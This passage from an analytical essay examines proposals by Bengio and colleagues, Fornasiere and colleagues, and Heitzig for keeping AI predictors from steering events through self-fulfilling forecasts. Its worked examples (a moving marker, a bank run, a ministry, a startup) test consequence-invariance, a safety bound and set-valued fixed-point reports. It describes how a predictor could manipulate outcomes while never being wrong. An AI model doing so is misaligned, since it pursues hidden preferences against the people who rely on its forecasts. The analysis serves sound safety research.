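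The main example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. Any released forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right makes itself true, so a predictor could steer the marker without being wrong. To bring the marker to +5, the predictor could forecast 75% whenever the marker was left of +5 and 25% whenever it was right of +5. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this. Left and right are mirror images under the prior, so if it forecasts 75% at −3, it must forecast 25% at +3, which pushes the marker away from +5.

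The same predictor could still steer the marker towards 0, because mirroring leaves that behaviour unchanged. The example also assumes a prior under which all possible released forecasts are equally likely. More generally, the protection depends on how many suitable relabellings exist, and Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it.

In the ministry's question, a shortage and a month with free beds are not interchangeable, because different events lead to each and the hospital records make one more likely. Few relabellings, if any, would swap them while leaving everything else in order. The formal definition therefore probably puts little constraint on whether a Predictor favours shortages, and most of the protection has to come from the simpler rule against training on consequences. Bengio and colleagues argue that common violations of that rule also violate the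 formal definition, but they leave the exact relationship to future work. They also acknowledge that outsiders could hardly verify the formal property by testing the system's answers.

#### What the safety theorem leaves open

Without an explicit reward for consequences, training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this at any step of training:

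P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R.

Before training, the network's random starting values determine which Predictor it is. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at that stage among those with nearly the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can increase this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The theorem follows easily once such a C exists. It is harder to show that the product of R and C is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that it is because coordinated errors are rare, but they do not prove it for any realistic system.

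Only as an illustration, they suppose that the guardrail for their mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is so small almost entirely because the errors are assumed to be independent. A Predictor with one false belief about how people become suicidal could misjudge thousands of conversations in the same way.

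Researchers could test the claim by training many Predictors from different starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute a low estimate of R, but finding none would not confirm it. LawZero describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

The theorem also concerns harms that require many errors or very large ones. But a forecast of 90% can ruin the bank without any error, because it is self-consistent, meaning that issuing it makes it accurate. The Scaffold therefore has to prevent this harm even if the Predictor is perfect.

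### Several self-consistent answers, or none

When several answers are self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to choose by explicit, audited criteria, which may include the training objective, calibration on the existing dataset, how closely an answer satisfies the equation, and the Predictor's own estimates of harm. In the bank's case, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all satisfy the equation exactly and come from the same Predictor, so the Scaffold can't choose between them by accuracy. If the specified harm is a bank run, choosing the answer with the least estimated harm gives 0.1.

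The Scaffold then deliberately steers the world towards a lower risk of a run. Bengio and colleagues accept this because people can inspect the rule, whereas a preference inside a neural network might stay hidden. An audit can show which rule the Scaffold follows, but people still have to agree on what counts as harm.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest in a note that the null action could be chosen without considering its consequences, for example by picking the prediction that "commits the least about the future". They don't define this phrase. If it means the probability closest to 50%, the newspaper would print 0.6, and a run would be six times as likely as with 0.1. Such a rule gives the system no room to pursue its own preferences, but it also misses an easy way to protect depositors.

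If no answer satisfies the equation, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest. In the earlier example, the ministry acts only when it reads a probability above 0.5. The closest answer is 0.5, which is off by 0.10 because the true probability without measures is 0.60. An answer of 0.55 is off by 0.45 because it makes the ministry act, which cuts the risk to 0.10. Minimising the error therefore leaves the city with six times the risk that minimising harm would.

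The null action no longer affects which number the system calculates, but it still determines whether that number is released, because the guardrail compares the risk after release with the risk after *noprediction*. Suppose the specified harm is a shortage and the threshold is a 0.5 increase in log-odds. In the original ministry example, the probability of a shortage is 0.40 after the self-consistent answer and 0.25 after a silence. The log-odds are about 0.69 higher with the answer, so the Scaffold withholds it. If officials have learned to ignore blank screens, the probability after a silence is 0.575, and the Scaffold releases the same answer.

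### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig proposes a method that leaves the Scaffold no choice between self-consistent answers. He introduces it by criticising counterfactual questions, and cites Fornasiere and colleagues among those who suggest them. He writes that the simplest version assumes that the answer is deleted or has no effect on the world. But the wording about deletion appears in the 2025 proposal, and Fornasiere and colleagues instead name an output, q, in their question.

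His objection to a false premise therefore doesn't apply to their question. Once the Scaffold has released 0.40, "if you were to output 0.40" describes the reader's actual situation. His own method needs the same kind of estimate, since it starts from the probability of an event after each report the oracle might give.

Those reports are sets of probabilities, such as "between 0.10 and 0.40". Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the oracle reports the set C. Requiring only that f(C) lie in C is too weak, because it allows the report "between 0 and 1" for every question. It also allows both {0.1} and {0.9} when each forecast makes itself true, so the oracle would still have to choose between them.

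Heitzig therefore requires *strong self-consistency*:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

A reader might narrow the report C down to some smaller set C′ and act on that. The equation requires C to contain the probability that results from each possible C′ and nothing else, so the oracle can't add unnecessary values. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that the equation has a smallest solution, which is contained in all the others. The oracle must report this set, called the *least fixed point*, so it has no choice about what to report.

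#### The founder's startup

For the founder who asks about her startup's chances, an announcement of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 makes itself true. The reactions to other single numbers follow

g(p) = p − (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(25p/12 + 25/36).

Repeatedly asking what would happen after the latest number leads to 0.1 from any start below 0.8, and to 0.9 from any start above it. The founder also dislikes ambiguity. If she reads a set with midpoint m and width w, the probability of success is

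f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) · g(m) + 0.6w · 0.4,

where 0.4 is the probability of success if the oracle gives no answer. Wider sets therefore pull the outcome towards 0.4.

The least fixed point contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the calculation starts from 0.4, below the point where forecasts begin to lead upwards. Heitzig also offers an even-handed version that includes every self-consistent forecast. Here there are three, and this version gives the whole interval from 0.10 to 0.90. After reading that, the founder succeeds with a probability of about 0.41. Such an answer is little help to someone deciding whether to leave her job.

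Heitzig can restrict the reports to intervals to avoid scattered points. He proves that, under two conditions, the answer is the smallest self-consistent interval, which runs from the probability after no answer, a, to the self-consistent number that repeated questioning reaches from a. The first condition is that the reaction to single numbers is continuous and never falls as the announced number rises. The second, the *no-overshoot condition*, is that reporting a set never produces a probability outside the range that its individual numbers would produce.

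The founder's dislike of ambiguity violates the no-overshoot condition. If she reacted only to the midpoint of an interval, the theorem would apply. Repeated questioning would lead from 0.40 to 0.31, then 0.23, and eventually to 0.10, so the oracle would report [0.10, 0.40]. But if investors took the lack of an answer as a good sign, and this gave the startup a probability of 0.85, the oracle would report [0.85, 0.90].

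### The null action that anchors the set

The founder's two intervals differ only because of the probability that results when the oracle gives no answer. Heitzig calls this probability the *anchor* and writes it f(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. Because the empty set is a subset of every set, strong self-consistency requires every possible report to contain f(∅). The calculation of the least fixed point also starts from f(∅).

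Heitzig suggests reading ∅ as a refusal to answer, "and hence as a no-information baseline". But people can infer a great deal from a refusal, as officials did when they took a blank screen for a blocked warning. Heitzig presents his rule as having no parameters beyond the kinds of set the oracle may report. In practice, somebody must also decide what readers see when the oracle reports ∅, and that decision can change the answer.

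The ministry example is not in Heitzig's paper, and his interval theorem doesn't cover it because the reaction map falls as the forecast rises. His general construction still applies, so we can calculate the interval step by step under the no-overshoot condition, using the probability after a silence, 0.25, as the anchor. An official might settle on 0.25, which would make the probability of a shortage 0.475, so the interval must extend to 0.475. The numbers from 0.25 to 0.475 produce probabilities between 0.3625 and 0.475, which are already in the interval, so the calculation stops at [0.25, 0.475].

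The other three baselines give different intervals:

| Source of the anchor | Anchor | Probability after officials read the anchor | Smallest self-consistent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.25 | 0.475 | [0.25, 0.475] |
| System never existed | 0.35 | 0.425 | [0.35, 0.425] |
| Erased answer | 0.45 | 0.375 | [0.375, 0.45] |
| Unread answer | 0.55 | 0.325 | [0.325, 0.55] |

Applying the theorem anyway would give [0.25, 0.40] for silence, and that report would be wrong if an official settled on 0.25. If officials act on the midpoint of whatever interval they read, a separate result for linear reactions in Heitzig's appendix confirms the intervals in the table.

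The choice of anchor matters less here than the choice of baseline did for single numbers. When officials read the baseline answer itself, the gap between silence and an unread report was 15 percentage points. If they act on the midpoints of the intervals instead, the probabilities of a shortage are about 0.42 and 0.38, less than four points apart.

But the ministry's question has only one self-consistent number, 0.40, which the Scaffold could release without choosing anything. Heitzig's method instead gives an interval up to 22.5 percentage points wide, because it treats "no answer" as one way of narrowing down a report. An official who reads an interval may well pick one number from it, but it is hard to see why she would react as if the oracle had refused to answer.

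Heitzig's construction can't simply leave out the empty set, ∅. If strong self-consistency ignored it, ∅ would satisfy the equation and be the smallest solution, so the oracle would never report anything. Forbidding the oracle to report ∅ would fix this for the ministry, where the smallest remaining answer is {0.40}, but for the founder it would bring back the choice between {0.1}, {0.8} and {0.9}.

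When several numbers are self-consistent, the anchor can determine the whole message. In the earlier bank example, the probability of a run after a missing forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.86 as readers learned what a missing forecast meant. Heitzig's interval method reports exactly 0.10 when the anchor is 0.10 and [0.86, 0.90] when it is 0.86, even though the bank is the same. (The bank's reaction map falls very slightly for forecasts below 0.7%, but the calculation never reaches them.) The even-handed version would report [0.10, 0.90] both times, which removes the effect of the anchor but tells depositors very little.

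The anchor also makes no difference in the example of the ministry that acts only when it reads a probability above 0.5. No single number is self-consistent there, but Heitzig's method gives the interval [0.10, 0.60] for any anchor in that range. The ends of the interval are the probabilities of a shortage with and without emergency measures. An official could use them to decide whether to act, but only if she also knew which number goes with which decision.
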